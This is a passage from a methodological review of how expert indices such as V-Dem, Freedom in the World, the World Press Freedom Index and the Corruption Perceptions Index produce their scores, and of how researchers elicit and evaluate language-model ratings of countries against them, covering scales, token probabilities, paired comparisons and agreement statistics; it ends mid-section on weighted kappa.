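# How well language models reproduce expert ratings of democracy, corruption and press freedom

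## What the expert indices measure and how their scores are made

Expert indices are country scores based wholly or partly on the judgement of people who know the countries. Scholars, aid agencies, investors and journalists use them to compare how democratic a country's government is, how corrupt its officials are and how freely its press works, none of which can be counted directly. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. The American organisation Freedom House publishes *Freedom in the World*. Reporters Without Borders, known by its French initials RSF, compiles the World Press Freedom Index. Transparency International, an anti-corruption movement with a secretariat in Berlin, compiles the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI).

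A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, will usually give a number when a user asks it to rate a country. Researchers compare these numbers with the published expert scores, which they use as the benchmark. The expert scores are themselves estimates. Each organisation produces them differently, and its method affects what a gap between a model's number and the expert score can mean.

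### V-Dem: from an expert's answer to an estimate

V-Dem scored 179 countries for 2025 in version 16 of its dataset, the current edition. The dataset has several hundred indicators, each a specific question about a country's political system. It also has five indices, running from 0 to 1, which combine dozens of indicators under different definitions of democracy. Research assistants record observable facts, but most indicators need judgement and go to country experts, typically five or more for each indicator. V-Dem draws on over 4,200 of these experts, who work independently. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) note in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that most of them rate only one country.

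One indicator asks about freedom from political killings, meaning killings by the state or its agents, without due process, to get rid of political opponents. The expert picks one of five answers, here in short paraphrase:

- 0, not respected: killings are systematic, and top leaders typically incite and approve them.
- 1, weakly respected: killings are frequent, and top leaders do not actively work to prevent them.
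- 2, somewhat respected: killings happen occasionally, typically without incitement from the top.
- 3, mostly respected: there are a few isolated cases, which top leaders neither incite nor approve.
- 4, fully respected: there are none.

Experts can't just look up the answers, since many states hide what they do. They may also interpret the wording differently. Two experts with the same information may disagree on where "somewhat" ends and "mostly" begins, and averaging their answers would mix this difference in interpretation with any real disagreement about the country.

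Pemstein and colleagues separate the two with a measurement model, a statistical account of how an expert comes to give an answer. They suppose that each country has, in each year, a true position on a continuous underlying scale. Each expert perceives that position with some random error, then picks the category into which the perception falls. The points at which an expert moves from one category to the next are that expert's rater thresholds, and they can differ from one expert to another. The probability that an expert chooses category k is

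Pr(y = k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

where

- y is the answer the expert gives, and k is a category, counted from the bottom (on the killings question, the answer coded 0 is k = 1 and the answer coded 4 is k = 5);
- z is the country's true position on the underlying scale in that year, the same for every expert who rates it;
- τₖ is the expert's threshold at the top of category k and τₖ₋₁ the threshold at the bottom of it, with no floor under the lowest category (τ₀ = −∞) and no ceiling over the highest (τ₅ = +∞);
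- σ is the typical size of the expert's errors of perception;
- F is a cumulative distribution function, in the standard version that of the normal curve, so that F(x) is the share of the bell curve lying below x.

The left-hand term is the chance that the expert's perception falls below the category's upper limit. Subtracting the chance that it falls below the lower limit gives the chance that it falls within the category.

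Take an invented case. Ana and Ben rate the same country, whose true position is z = 1.0, and both perceive it equally well, with σ = 0.5. Ana is the more lenient. For her, "somewhat respected" covers the stretch from −0.5 to 0.5 and "mostly respected" the stretch from 0.5 to 2.0. For Ben, "somewhat" runs from 0.0 to 1.5 and "mostly" from 1.5 to 2.5. The probability that Ana answers "mostly" is

F((2.0 − 1.0)/0.5) − F((0.5 − 1.0)/0.5) = F(2) − F(−1) = 0.977 − 0.159 = 0.82.

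For Ben, the same answer has a probability of F(3) − F(1) = 0.999 − 0.841 = 0.16, while "somewhat" has a probability of F(1) − F(−2) = 0.841 − 0.023 = 0.82. So Ana will probably write 3 and Ben 2, although they see the country the same way. Their raw answers average 2.5 and appear to show a disagreement that does not exist. With the thresholds known, the two answers are compatible. Leaving error aside, Ana's 3 puts the country between 0.5 and 2.0 and Ben's 2 puts it between 0.0 and 1.5, so both can be right if it lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Conversely, if both had written 3, they might still have had different conditions in mind.

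The size of an expert's error also affects her answers, separately from her thresholds. If Ana's σ were 2.0 instead of 0.5 and her thresholds stayed the same, her chance of answering "mostly" would drop from 0.82 to 0.29, because her perception would more often fall outside the range for that answer. The measurement model gives less weight to answers from experts with a larger σ.

Nobody observes thresholds directly, and an expert's ratings of Peru alone reveal little about how strictly she would have rated Poland. V-Dem therefore collects overlapping ratings. Some experts, called bridge coders, rate a second country over a long period, and others, called lateral coders, rate several additional countries for a single year. Since 2016 V-Dem has also asked experts in every survey round to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that require no local knowledge.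 Because everyone can rate the same vignette, differences in the ratings reveal differences in thresholds. Pemstein and colleagues also assume that experts on the same country have similar thresholds, which helps where few ratings overlap.

The overlap between experts' ratings of different countries is often small, and the statistical assumptions then matter. Several northern European countries receive near-perfect marks from every expert for decades. When the team used the conventional starting assumption that any country is probably near the middle of the scale, the estimates for some of these countries moved towards the middle. The Netherlands' estimated freedom from political killings dropped in 2013–2014, the only period in which all the raters agreed that there were none. The team now starts each country from the average of its experts' raw answers, weighted by how confident the experts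 said they were, and adjusts from there as far as the overlapping ratings allow. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that scores still may not be fully comparable between countries. Comparing one country with itself over time is more reliable than comparing two countries whose scores differ slightly and whose experts have little overlap.

V-Dem publishes the results for each indicator in several forms: on the underlying scale, as a whole-number category, and as a decimal on the original answer scale (0 to 4 for political killings). The decimal form is easy to compare with a language model's answer, but Pemstein and colleagues warn that the step from 1.0 to 1.5 may not equal the step from 1.5 to 2.0. Each estimate comes with a 68% interval, which has a 68% probability of containing the true value if the measurement model is right. Intervals are wider where experts disagree or are few, as for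 most years before 1900, when a country generally has only one. V-Dem carries this uncertainty into the indices it builds from the indicators. For the United States in 2025, after a steep one-year fall, V-Dem gives a best estimate of 0.57 on its Liberal Democracy Index, with a low estimate of 0.51 and a high one of 0.62. A language model that answered 0.60 would therefore differ from the best estimate but still fall within V-Dem's range.

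### Freedom in the World and the World Press Freedom Index

Freedom House settles differences between raters by discussion. The 2026 edition of *Freedom in the World* covers 195 countries and 13 territories during 2025, and used 134 analysts and 28 advisers from universities, think tanks and human rights groups (Freedom House, 2026). An analyst uses news articles, academic work, reports by non-governmental organisations, professional contacts and research on the ground to draft a report on a country and propose scores. The analyst then defends the scores at a regional review meeting with staff and advisers. The published scores represent the consensus of analysts, advisers and staff, though Freedom House staff make the final decision.

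Freedom House rates each country on 25 questions, each worth 0 to 4 points. Ten concern political rights, such as whether the current head of government came to power through free and fair elections, and fifteen concern civil liberties. Each question has a list of subquestions to guide the analyst. Those on elections include whether voting was by secret ballot, whether women could stand and whether monitors could watch the count. The maximum is 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and Freedom House may deduct up to 4 points where someone has forcibly changed a territory's demographic make-up. It weights the two totals equally to decide whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

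Analysts start from the previous edition's scores and typically change one only if something during the year justifies it, such as a crackdown on the media or a first free election, although gradual change sometimes registers too. The score for whether elected officials actually determine policy is also usually capped at the average of the scores for the two questions on how those officials won office. A language model that rates each question from scratch follows neither rule unless the prompt spells it out, and its scores may differ from the published ones for that reason alone.

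Freedom House also measures something different from V-Dem. It rates the rights that people enjoy in practice, whoever restricts them, so insurgents and criminal gangs can lower a score, whereas V-Dem's question on political killings counts only those by the state and its agents. Freedom House acknowledges that some subjectivity is unavoidable, but its account of the scoring process includes no margin of error. The review meeting produces one whole number per question, and the published figure does not show any disagreement along the way.

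RSF has ranked countries by press freedom since 2002. In 2022 it changed both its method and its definition of press freedom. According to The Communication Initiative's *World Press Freedom Index*, RSF drew up the new definition with a panel of experts. It centres on journalists' ability to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest, without political, economic, legal or social interference and without threats to their safety. RSF scores each country from 0 to 100, with 100 the best, using a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets and a questionnaire it sends to press-freedom specialists, including journalists, academics and human rights defenders. It groups the results under five indicators: the political, legal, economic and sociocultural conditions for journalism, and the safety of journalists.

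Unlike the other three indices, the World Press Freedom Index is based partly on recorded events. Its count of abuses can include only those that somebody reported. RSF publishes scores and ranks without intervals around them. In the 2026 edition, which covers 180 countries and territories, RSF (2026) placed more than half of the world's countries in its two worst categories, "difficult" and "very serious", for the first time in the index's history. A series that crosses 2022 combines two different measures, which affects any comparison with a language model's answers.

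### The Corruption Perceptions Index

Transparency International compiles the CPI from ratings that other organisations have already made, not from a questionnaire of its own. The *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) scores 182 countries and territories from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). It uses 13 sources from 12 institutions, including the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The ratings come from country experts and businesspeople.

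The organizations do not all rate the same thing. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, has two experts per country judge whether officeholders who abuse their position face prosecution and how well the government contains corruption, scoring each question from 1 to 10. The Economist Intelligence Unit's analysts give one overall score from 0 to 4, guided by questions about bribes for contracts and misuse of public funds. The African Development Bank's economists rate the accountability of the executive, public access to information and the capture of the state by narrow interests.

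To put such different scales together, the method note for Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* prescribes a standard conversion. From a country's score in a source, subtract the source's average in a baseline year, divide by the source's standard deviation (a measure of spread) in that year, multiply by 20 and add 45:

converted score = 45 + 20 × (country's score − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

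The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) converts each source's ratings to a common scale using a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, the CPI's values in 2012, when the present scale began. Suppose a source with a baseline mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 gives a country 7 points. That is one standard deviation above the mean, so it converts to 65. If two other sources convert to 55 and 40, the country's CPI score is the average of the three, rounded to 53. A country needs at least three sources to be included. Transparency International also publishes a standard error and a confidence interval, which reflect how much a country's source scores differ. The interval can be narrow even when the experts behind each source disagreed. V-Dem's interval starts from disagreement among individual experts.

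Transparency International explains in *The ABCs of the CPI* that its Corruption Perceptions Index measures perceptions because corruption is very hard to measure directly, since it is mostly illegal and hidden, and comes to light only through scandals or prosecutions. The index covers bribery, diversion of public funds, nepotism and similar abuses in the public sector. It leaves out money laundering, tax fraud, corruption in private business and what ordinary citizens experience. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, scores 69, above France at 66, although the Transparency International report describes it as a weakly regulated financial hub where perpetrators of grand corruption invest stolen wealth. Both can be true because the score concerns only the domestic public sector. But a language model asked simply how corrupt the United Arab Emirates is might reasonably take the laundering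 into account, and a researcher would then record a difference of definition as an error.

The CPI also lags behind events. Its 2025 edition uses the African Development Bank's ratings for 2023 and a Freedom House survey of 29 countries, *Nations in Transit*, whose last edition covers events in 2023. Transparency International notes that the data had yet to fully reflect developments in the United States in 2025. The index is not independent of the others, because its 13 sources include V-Dem as well as the Freedom House survey. A language model that tracks V-Dem's corruption ratings will therefore tend to track the CPI to some extent, so matching both is weaker evidence than matching two independent indices.

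### The dispute over expert pessimism

V-Dem's measurement model accounts for random mistakes and for differences in how experts apply the answer categories, but Pemstein and colleagues say it largely assumes away any other systematic bias. If most experts shifted their judgements in the same direction in the same years, their answers would still agree with one another, and the model could not distinguish the shift from a real change in the world.

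The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that something like this has inflated the measured decline of democracy, often called backsliding. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues set out the argument step by step in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025). Experts keep hearing that democracy is in retreat worldwide and become pessimistic about the global trend. That pessimism leads them to give lower scores to the country they rate. The indices combine these scores into a global decline, which reinforces the original narrative. The indices could therefore show a steep decline even if levels of democracy were fairly stable.

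Marquardt and colleagues surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those coding in 2024, to test whether pessimism about democracy worldwide leads experts to be pessimistic about their own countries. Of those surveyed, 88% thought democracy had declined around the world over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about democracy worldwide were also more pessimistic about it in their own country. That correlation fits Little and Meng's account, but it would also appear if experts had seen democracy weaken at home and assumed the same was happening elsewhere.

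The team therefore randomised the order of the questions. About half of the experts answered a question on global democracy before describing the trend in their own country, and the rest did the reverse. If thinking about global democracy makes experts more pessimistic about their own country, the group that saw the global question first should report a worse local trend. On a scale from 0 (democracy has substantially declined) to 1 (it has substantially increased), that group averaged 0.31 and the other 0.35. The difference of −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.02) is not statistically significant.

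The survey also asked about the trend in local restaurant quality, which has no obvious connection to democracy. Question order did significantly affect these answers. Experts who saw the global question first averaged 0.63, and the rest averaged 0.71. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt worked and that experts did not let it influence their judgement of democracy. The data support that reading only weakly, because the effects on restaurants and democracy do not differ significantly from each other, and the interval for democracy is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on restaurants.

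The experiment was also limited because it only reminded experts of a view that nearly all of them already held, a weakness that Marquardt and colleagues credit Meng with pointing out. They calculate that a survey of this size would have had about an 87% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 but only a 34% chance of detecting one of 0.05. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of being reminded, but it provides little evidence about a small effect or the effect of years of exposure to bad news.

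Marquardt and colleagues also examined the scores themselves, comparing each expert's views with how far that expert's V-Dem ratings had moved between 2012 and 2023. Changes in ratings were more strongly associated with views of the local trend than with views of the global trend (coefficients of 0.16 and 0.09 on the indicators that make up the Liberal Democracy Index). The team then simulated how a panel with different views would have rated. With the pessimism found in the survey, the typical predicted change in a rating was −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1; with equally strong optimism it was 0.04. They call the effect minor, and it is small relative to the scale, but the average change that the surveyed experts had recorded on these same indicators was also only −0.03. If the association were entirely due to views affecting ratings, a neutral panel would have recorded almost no average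 decline. The analysis cannot show that it is, because experts who saw real deterioration would have both lowered their ratings and become more pessimistic about the world.

Some of the researchers helped build the V-Dem measurement model, so they have a stake in the answer. But they registered most of their analyses in advance, and Little and Meng commented on the design. The evidence makes it unlikely that pessimism alone produced the large declines in particular countries, where several experts changed their ratings substantially. A mild bias shared across experts may still have shifted the global average.

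### Why agreement is not accuracy

Comparing one index with another would not reveal a shared bias either. Ruohonen (2021), in *Reassessing Measures for Press Freedom*, examined eight press-freedom measures in 147 countries between 2001 and 2020, six from V-Dem and one each from RSF and Freedom House. They agreed closely enough for him to regard them as interchangeable in statistical research, but he noted that the measures can be valid relative to each other even if all of them measure press freedom poorly. The raters behind them read much the same news and reports, and many share a conception of what a free press is.

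The same limit applies when the new rater is a language model. Its training text includes the journalism, academic work and human rights reports that experts rely on, along with commentary on the indices themselves. If those sources make a country look worse than it is, the experts and the model can make the same error and agree perfectly. Disagreement is just as ambiguous. The model may lack information, use different thresholds, have answered a slightly different question, or be closer to the truth than the experts. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need evidence that depends on neither the experts nor the model. Such evidence is scarce for secret killings and hidden bribes, which is why the organisations turned to expert judgement.

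## Choosing the question and getting a number from the model

The number a language model gives for a country, its elicited rating, depends partly on how the researcher asks. Most comparisons with expert indices use a recall task, in which the model gets only the country's name and the year and answers from what it learned in training. The researcher has to choose the question, the scale, whether the model should set out evidence before it answers, and whether to ask about countries one at a time or in pairs. Most experiments on these choices had models rate short texts. They show how ratings can go wrong, but the effects may be larger or smaller when models rate countries.

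### One overall score or separate indicators

The simplest approach is to ask the model for a single score, such as how democratic Hungary is from 0 to 10. The model then has to choose its own definition of democracy, and the score does not show which one it used. An indicator covers one specific topic and comes with the wording that the experts saw. Indicators also show where the model and the experts disagree. For example, a model may match the experts on a country's elections but rate its media far more harshly, which a single score would hide.

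Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, asked two models V-Dem's questions in the exact wording of its codebook. They chose 54 indicators that feed V-Dem's main indices and that experts answer on a short ordered scale. They left out factual questions, such as the year a country introduced universal suffrage, because they wanted to test judgement rather than recall. With 171 countries, this came to 9,234 questions per model. Cost is now hardly an obstacle. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated nearly the same exercise with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, at a list price of $0.024 per 1,000 answers, or about 22 cents in all.

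A researcher who needs an overall score can combine the indicator ratings using the index's own rule. Asking a single question makes sense when the researcher wants to know what answer an ordinary user would get. It is also the natural choice for the CPI, which has no questionnaire of its own, as long as the prompt states Transparency International's definition of corruption.

### Which scale to offer

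A 0–10 scale without descriptions doesn't define where a 5 ends and a 6 begins, so a model may place that threshold differently from the experts. Human experts also differ from one another in this way, and V-Dem's measurement model adjusts for it. Describing the levels in words reduces the problem. On V-Dem's media-bias indicator, 0 means the media report only on the official party or carry no political coverage, and 4 means they treat all newsworthy parties more or less impartially. Including these descriptions in the prompt gives the model the same question as the experts, though it may still draw the lines between levels differently.

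The numbering of a scale also affects ratings. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. They used 16 versions of the scale, which differed in length (3 to 21 points) and in whether they included decimals or negative numbers. After all ratings were converted to a range of 0 to 1, changing one of these features moved a score by about 0.10 on average and put about a fifth of the texts in a different third of the scale.

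Toxicity was by far the most sensitive concept. Depending on the feature, 29% to 40% of comments changed category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. Toxicity runs from none to a great deal, rather than between two opposites as sentiment does, so negative numbers fit it badly. The models appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the midpoint. Corruption also runs from none to a great deal, so a scale from −5 to +5 would risk the same mistake, although Jo and colleagues tested only one concept of this type. Adding detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference to the sensitivity. This isn't evidence against using V-Dem's worded levels, because every prompt in the experiment already described the low, middle and high points of the scale.

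The direction of a scale can also cause problems. The CPI gives its highest scores to the cleanest countries, so a prompt that asks how corrupt a country is from 0 to 100 has to state whether 100 means most or least corrupt. Evidence on reversed scales is thin. Denney and DiGiuseppe report one indirect check with JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They used it to judge survey answers about a possible US debt default, including answers from one group meant to feel uncertain about the outcome and another meant to feel certain. When JEV picked the more uncertain of two answers, the first group scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the second. When it rated each answer for certainty, the first group scored 0.19 standard deviations lower. Both methods led to the same conclusion, but the effect sizes are hard to compare because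 one method used pairs of answers and the other used single ratings.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of scale length by comparing six models with twelve graduate students on 150 items. Agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation that reaches 1 when the scores are identical, was 0.85 on a 0–5 scale, 0.84 on 0–100 and 0.81 on 0–10. However, 0–100 worked best for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, and 0–10 worked best for grading chatbot answers. Differences this small are little reason to depart from the index's own scale.

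A 0–100 scale also offers less precision than it appears to, because models favour a few round numbers. A model that rated countries only in multiples of five could not separate a CPI score of 66 from one of 67. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their answers to test questions. For each model, three values made up 78% to 92% of the replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models still gave values near the top. For every model, a 0–20 scale separated right from wrong answers better than a 0–100 scale did. Confidence ratings are a special case because they are usually high, but models also favour a few numbers in other tasks. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that one version of Meta's Llama gave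 either 1 or 8 to most campaign advertisements on a 1–9 scale. They suspect that training text is partly responsible. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

### The most likely answer and the weighted mean

A language model does not compute a single answer. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one, and the reply shows only the token it selects. The most likely answer is the level with the highest probability. The probability-weighted mean uses all the levels:

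s = (1/p) × Σ P(k) × k

where k is a level on the scale, P(k) is the probability of that level, and p is the total probability of all the levels. Dividing by p corrects for any probability that the model gives to something other than a rating, such as the first word of a refusal.

Take two invented countries on a scale from 0 to 4:

| | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Most likely | Weighted mean |
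|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.45 |
| Country Y | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 2 | 1.75 |

For X the mean is 0.05 × 1 + 0.50 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.45. If the researcher reads only the reply, both countries get a 2, although the model's probabilities lean towards 3 for one and towards 1 for the other. The weighted mean keeps that difference and is easier to compare with V-Dem's decimal estimates. In the tests by Licht and colleagues, weighting improved the scores in most cases. However, the weighted mean treats the steps between levels as equal, and V-Dem's methodologists warn that they may not be.

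Weighting answers by their probabilities makes little difference when nearly all the probability is on one answer. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked GPT-6 Luna which of two European parties was further to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Some companies also limit access to the probabilities. OpenAI returns only those of the five most probable tokens at each position for this model, and Anthropic returns none. Short scales help here too, because some models split a two-digit number into two tokens, so the first token's probabilities cover only the first digit. Without access to probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times and average the replies, which approximates the probability-weighted mean if the service draws its replies at random.

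### A number at once or evidence first

Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, used four models to score the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, decade by decade. Each model first listed the main events and trends of the decade. Songhori then gave the model that list and a 0–10 scale with a description of each band, and asked for the scores. Researchers can check the list and easily discard a rating that relies on, for example, a coup in the wrong decade. But all four models received identical prompts, so comparing them shows how the models differ, not whether the list improved the scores.

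Songhori also included the scores from earlier decades in each request, to keep ratings from fluctuating in quiet periods. Songhori acknowledges that this can carry an early mistake into later ratings. Freedom House's analysts also start from earlier scores. A researcher could imitate them by giving the model its own rating for the previous year, rather than the published score, which would reveal most of the answer.

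Asking for evidence before the rating can interfere with the weighted mean. Licht and colleagues avoided doing so because earlier research had found that written reasoning can collapse the spread of probabilities over the possible answers. OpenAI returns no probabilities when GPT-6 Luna reasons before answering. But Jo and colleagues found that more reasoning made three open models slightly less sensitive to the format of the scale. A reasonable compromise is to ask for the number immediately in the main run, then repeat a sample of countries with evidence first. If the two sets of ratings differ much, the result depends on the method and the researcher should report both.

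### Comparing two countries at a time

Instead of rating each country, a model can say which of two has the freer press. The researcher then turns many such answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each country has a score z and that the probability of the model choosing country i over country j is

P(i over j) = e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ)

Two countries with equal scores each have a probability of one half, and the further apart the scores, the more one-sided the answers.

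Suppose a model compares each pair of three invented countries, Arda, Beru and Cova, 20 times. It chooses Arda over Beru 15 times, Beru over Cova 15 times and Arda over Cova 18 times. Under the formula, the odds of choosing i over j equal e^(zᵢ − zⱼ), so odds of 15 to 5, or 3, mean a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 between the two scores. If Cova's score is set at 0, Beru's is 1.10 and Arda's is 2.20. The Arda–Cova result fits these scores, because a gap of 2.20 implies odds of 9 to 1, or 18 out of 20. Real answers seldom fit exactly, so software finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

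Adding 5 to all three scores would leave every probability unchanged, so the scale has no fixed zero. It can show that Arda's press is freer than Cova's, but not whether either is free. Paired comparison therefore suits questions about ranking. To test level agreement (whether ratings match the benchmark in absolute size), the researcher would have to anchor the scale using some countries' benchmark scores.

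Real models are also far more consistent than the one in the example. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated 493 comparisons, JEV chose the same winner in 98.6% of them. If Arda won every time, no finite score would fit best, because a larger gap would always fit better. Researchers avoid this problem by matching each item with many different opponents and using a Bayesian version of the statistical model, which assumes from the start that extreme scores are unlikely.

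Comparing all 171 countries with one another would take 14,535 requests per indicator, while comparing each with 20 random opponents would take 3,420. When only some pairs are compared, the Bradley-Terry model has an advantage over counting wins, because a count gives the same credit for beating North Korea as for beating Norway. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Liusie and colleagues in which the two methods performed almost identically with every pair, but Bradley-Terry did slightly but consistently better with a subset. Each pair should go to the language model in both orders, because swapping the order changed JEV's choice in 8.8% of the pairs in one of its tasks, though nearly all of these were close calls.

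*Scaling Open-ended Survey Responses Using LLM-Paired Comparisons* (DiGiuseppe and Flynn, 2026) provides the best-known evidence for comparing in pairs. Six models judged how much knowledge of interest rates Americans showed in written explanations. Among models with more than 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scales built from pairs agreed more closely than 0–10 ratings did. Comparing in pairs took about twenty times as many requests.

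This result applies only partly to countries. The models in the study could read both explanations, whereas a model comparing Peru with Poland has to rely on what it remembers, and several models may agree because they learned from the same sources. The study also compared pairs with a 0–10 rating, so it does not show that pairs would beat V-Dem's worded levels. Licht and colleagues' results suggest that they may not. In three sets of American political texts, paired comparisons beat simple ratings, but probability-weighted ratings did as well or better when the prompt included five worked examples.

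In a closer parallel, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare European parties in pairs, using only the parties' names (*Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*). The resulting left–right scale had a correlation of about 0.77 with expert placements. It largely failed to track how parties moved between elections, though party manifestos and voter surveys mostly failed to match the experts' changes too. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason for caution about using paired comparisons to measure democratic decline. Single ratings are the better starting point for an indicator whose levels are already described in words. Paired comparisons are worth the extra requests when only the ranking matters and no good worded scale exists.

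### Settings to fix and report

Another researcher can repeat the exercise only with the following details:

- The exact model version. Weidmann and colleagues give theirs as GPT-4o-2024-08-06, since a provider can change the model behind a product name.
- The year in question and the edition of the index. Weidmann and colleagues used V-Dem's scores for 2023 because V-Dem released them after both models' training data ended.
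- The order of the countries. They shuffled it for each question, in case one answer influenced the next.
- The number of repeats and the way of combining them. Di Leo and colleagues took the most common of seven answers.
- The temperature, which controls how much replies vary between repeats. Li and colleagues found that it had little effect on agreement with people, but it determines what repeats can show.
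- Whether web search was on. With search, the model can look up the published score, and the exercise no longer tests what it learned in training.
- Whether reasoning was on, and at what level.

Researchers also need a rule for handling non-answers. In the study by Weidmann and colleagues, Llama 3.1 failed to answer 45 of the 9,234 questions and GPT-4o only 5. Prompts can fail much more often. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to label 945 tweets without giving it examples, it answered 941 of them in full sentences. Songhori's program sends one reminder after a malformed reply, then tries to extract a number from the text, and reports an error if that fails. Filling a gap with the midpoint of the scale would be worse than leaving it empty, because it would invent a moderate rating for a country that the model may have had difficulty rating.

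### A sample protocol for one V-Dem indicator

V-Dem's indicator of academic and cultural freedom measures how freely people can teach, research and create on political subjects. At level 0, censorship and intimidation are frequent. At level 1, direct criticism of the government mostly leads to repression. At level 2, only strong criticism leads to repression, and only sometimes. At level 3, there are a few limits, with rare and mild penalties. At level 4, there are no limits.

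1. Take the benchmark scores for 2025 from version 16 of the dataset, as decimals on the 0–4 scale, with their 68% intervals. Record whether V-Dem published them before the model's training data ended.
2. List all 179 countries, shuffle them, and send each one in a fresh conversation.
3. Use the same prompt throughout, without naming V-Dem, so as not to invite the model to recall a published score:

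> Answer the question below about [country] as it was in 2025. Choose the level that fits best. [Question and levels 0 to 4, copied from the codebook.] Reply with one digit and nothing else.

4. Turn web search and reasoning off. Leave the temperature at the provider's default and write it down.
5. Request the token probabilities and calculate the weighted mean over the digits 0 to 4. Keep the most likely digit as well. If the service returns no probabilities, or omits some of the digits, ask 20 times and average the replies.
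6. If a reply is not a digit from 0 to 4, send the request once more. After a second failure, record the country as missing and name it in the results.
7. Repeat the run with the numbering reversed, so that 0 is the freest level, and subtract each rating from 4. Then ask about 30 randomly chosen countries again in two steps, first for the relevant events of 2025 and then for the rating. Report the average shift in each case and how many countries move to a different whole number.
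8. Publish the prompts, the settings, the dates and every raw reply.

With token probabilities available, the whole protocol takes 418 requests before any retries.

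## Measuring agreement between a model and an index

A model's elicited ratings can agree with an index's benchmark scores in several ways. The two may put countries in the same order, give them the same scores, spread them equally far apart, or rise and fall together over time. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single figure is rarely enough to describe agreement.

### A constructed example

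In this invented example, an index scores five countries from 0 to 100 and two models rate the same countries.

| Country | Benchmark | Model A | Difference | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | −20 | 80 | −10 |
| Q | 75 | 60 | −15 | 85 | +10 |
| R | 60 | 46 | −14 | 60 | 0 |
| S | 45 | 34 | −11 | 35 | −10 |
| T | 30 | 20 | −10 | 40 | +10 |

Spearman correlation compares only the rank order. Model A ranks the countries exactly as the index does, so its Spearman correlation is 1. Pearson correlation, or r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With B for the benchmark, M for the model and bars for averages,

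r = Σ(B − B̄)(M − M̄) / √(Σ(B − B̄)² × Σ(M − M̄)²) = 1890 / √(2250 × 1592) = 0.999.

Model A rated every country lower than the index did. For example, it gave Q a 60, which is the index's score for R. Neither correlation shows these low ratings, but the mean signed difference of −14 does. Positive and negative differences cancel out in a signed mean, however, so model B gets a perfect 0 despite missing four countries by 10 points each. The mean absolute difference ignores the sign, so it counts these misses.

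The slope of the model's ratings on the index measures spread. For model A it is 1890 / 2250 = 0.84, so two countries 10 points apart on the index are about 8.4 points apart in the model's ratings.

| Statistic | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | rank order | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pearson correlation | closeness to a straight line | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Mean signed difference | average harshness or leniency | −14 | 0 |
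| Mean absolute difference | typical size of a miss | 14 | 8 |
| Slope on the benchmark | spread, mixed with random error | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Model A is better for ranking countries, and model B is better for estimating a country's score. Adding 14 points to all of model A's ratings would cut its mean absolute difference from the index to 2.8, well below model B's. But the researcher needs the index's scores to know how much to add, so the correction is useful mainly for countries or years that the index has not covered, and only if model A underrates them by the same amount.

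Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a new instrument against an established one. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, recommend reporting the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, a range that should contain about 95% of cases. This range is −22 to −6 for model A and −20 to 20 for model B. Five countries are far too few to estimate it reliably, and the method assumes that the differences do not grow or shrink along the scale, but model A's do. Still, unlike an average, the range gives readers an idea of how wrong a single country's rating might be.

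### Whole-number codes

When both the model and the experts choose from a few levels described in words, the simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of cases in which they choose the same level. But if the experts put 80% of countries at level 4, a model that answers 4 for every country reaches 80% agreement. Exact agreement also treats a miss by one level the same as a miss by four. Counting any answer within one level of the experts' level as agreement gives credit for near misses, but on a 0–4 scale a model that always answered 2 would then agree with three of the five possible expert scores.

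Weighted kappa deals with both weaknesses. It gives each miss a penalty, usually the square of the distance, and compares the average penalty with what chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

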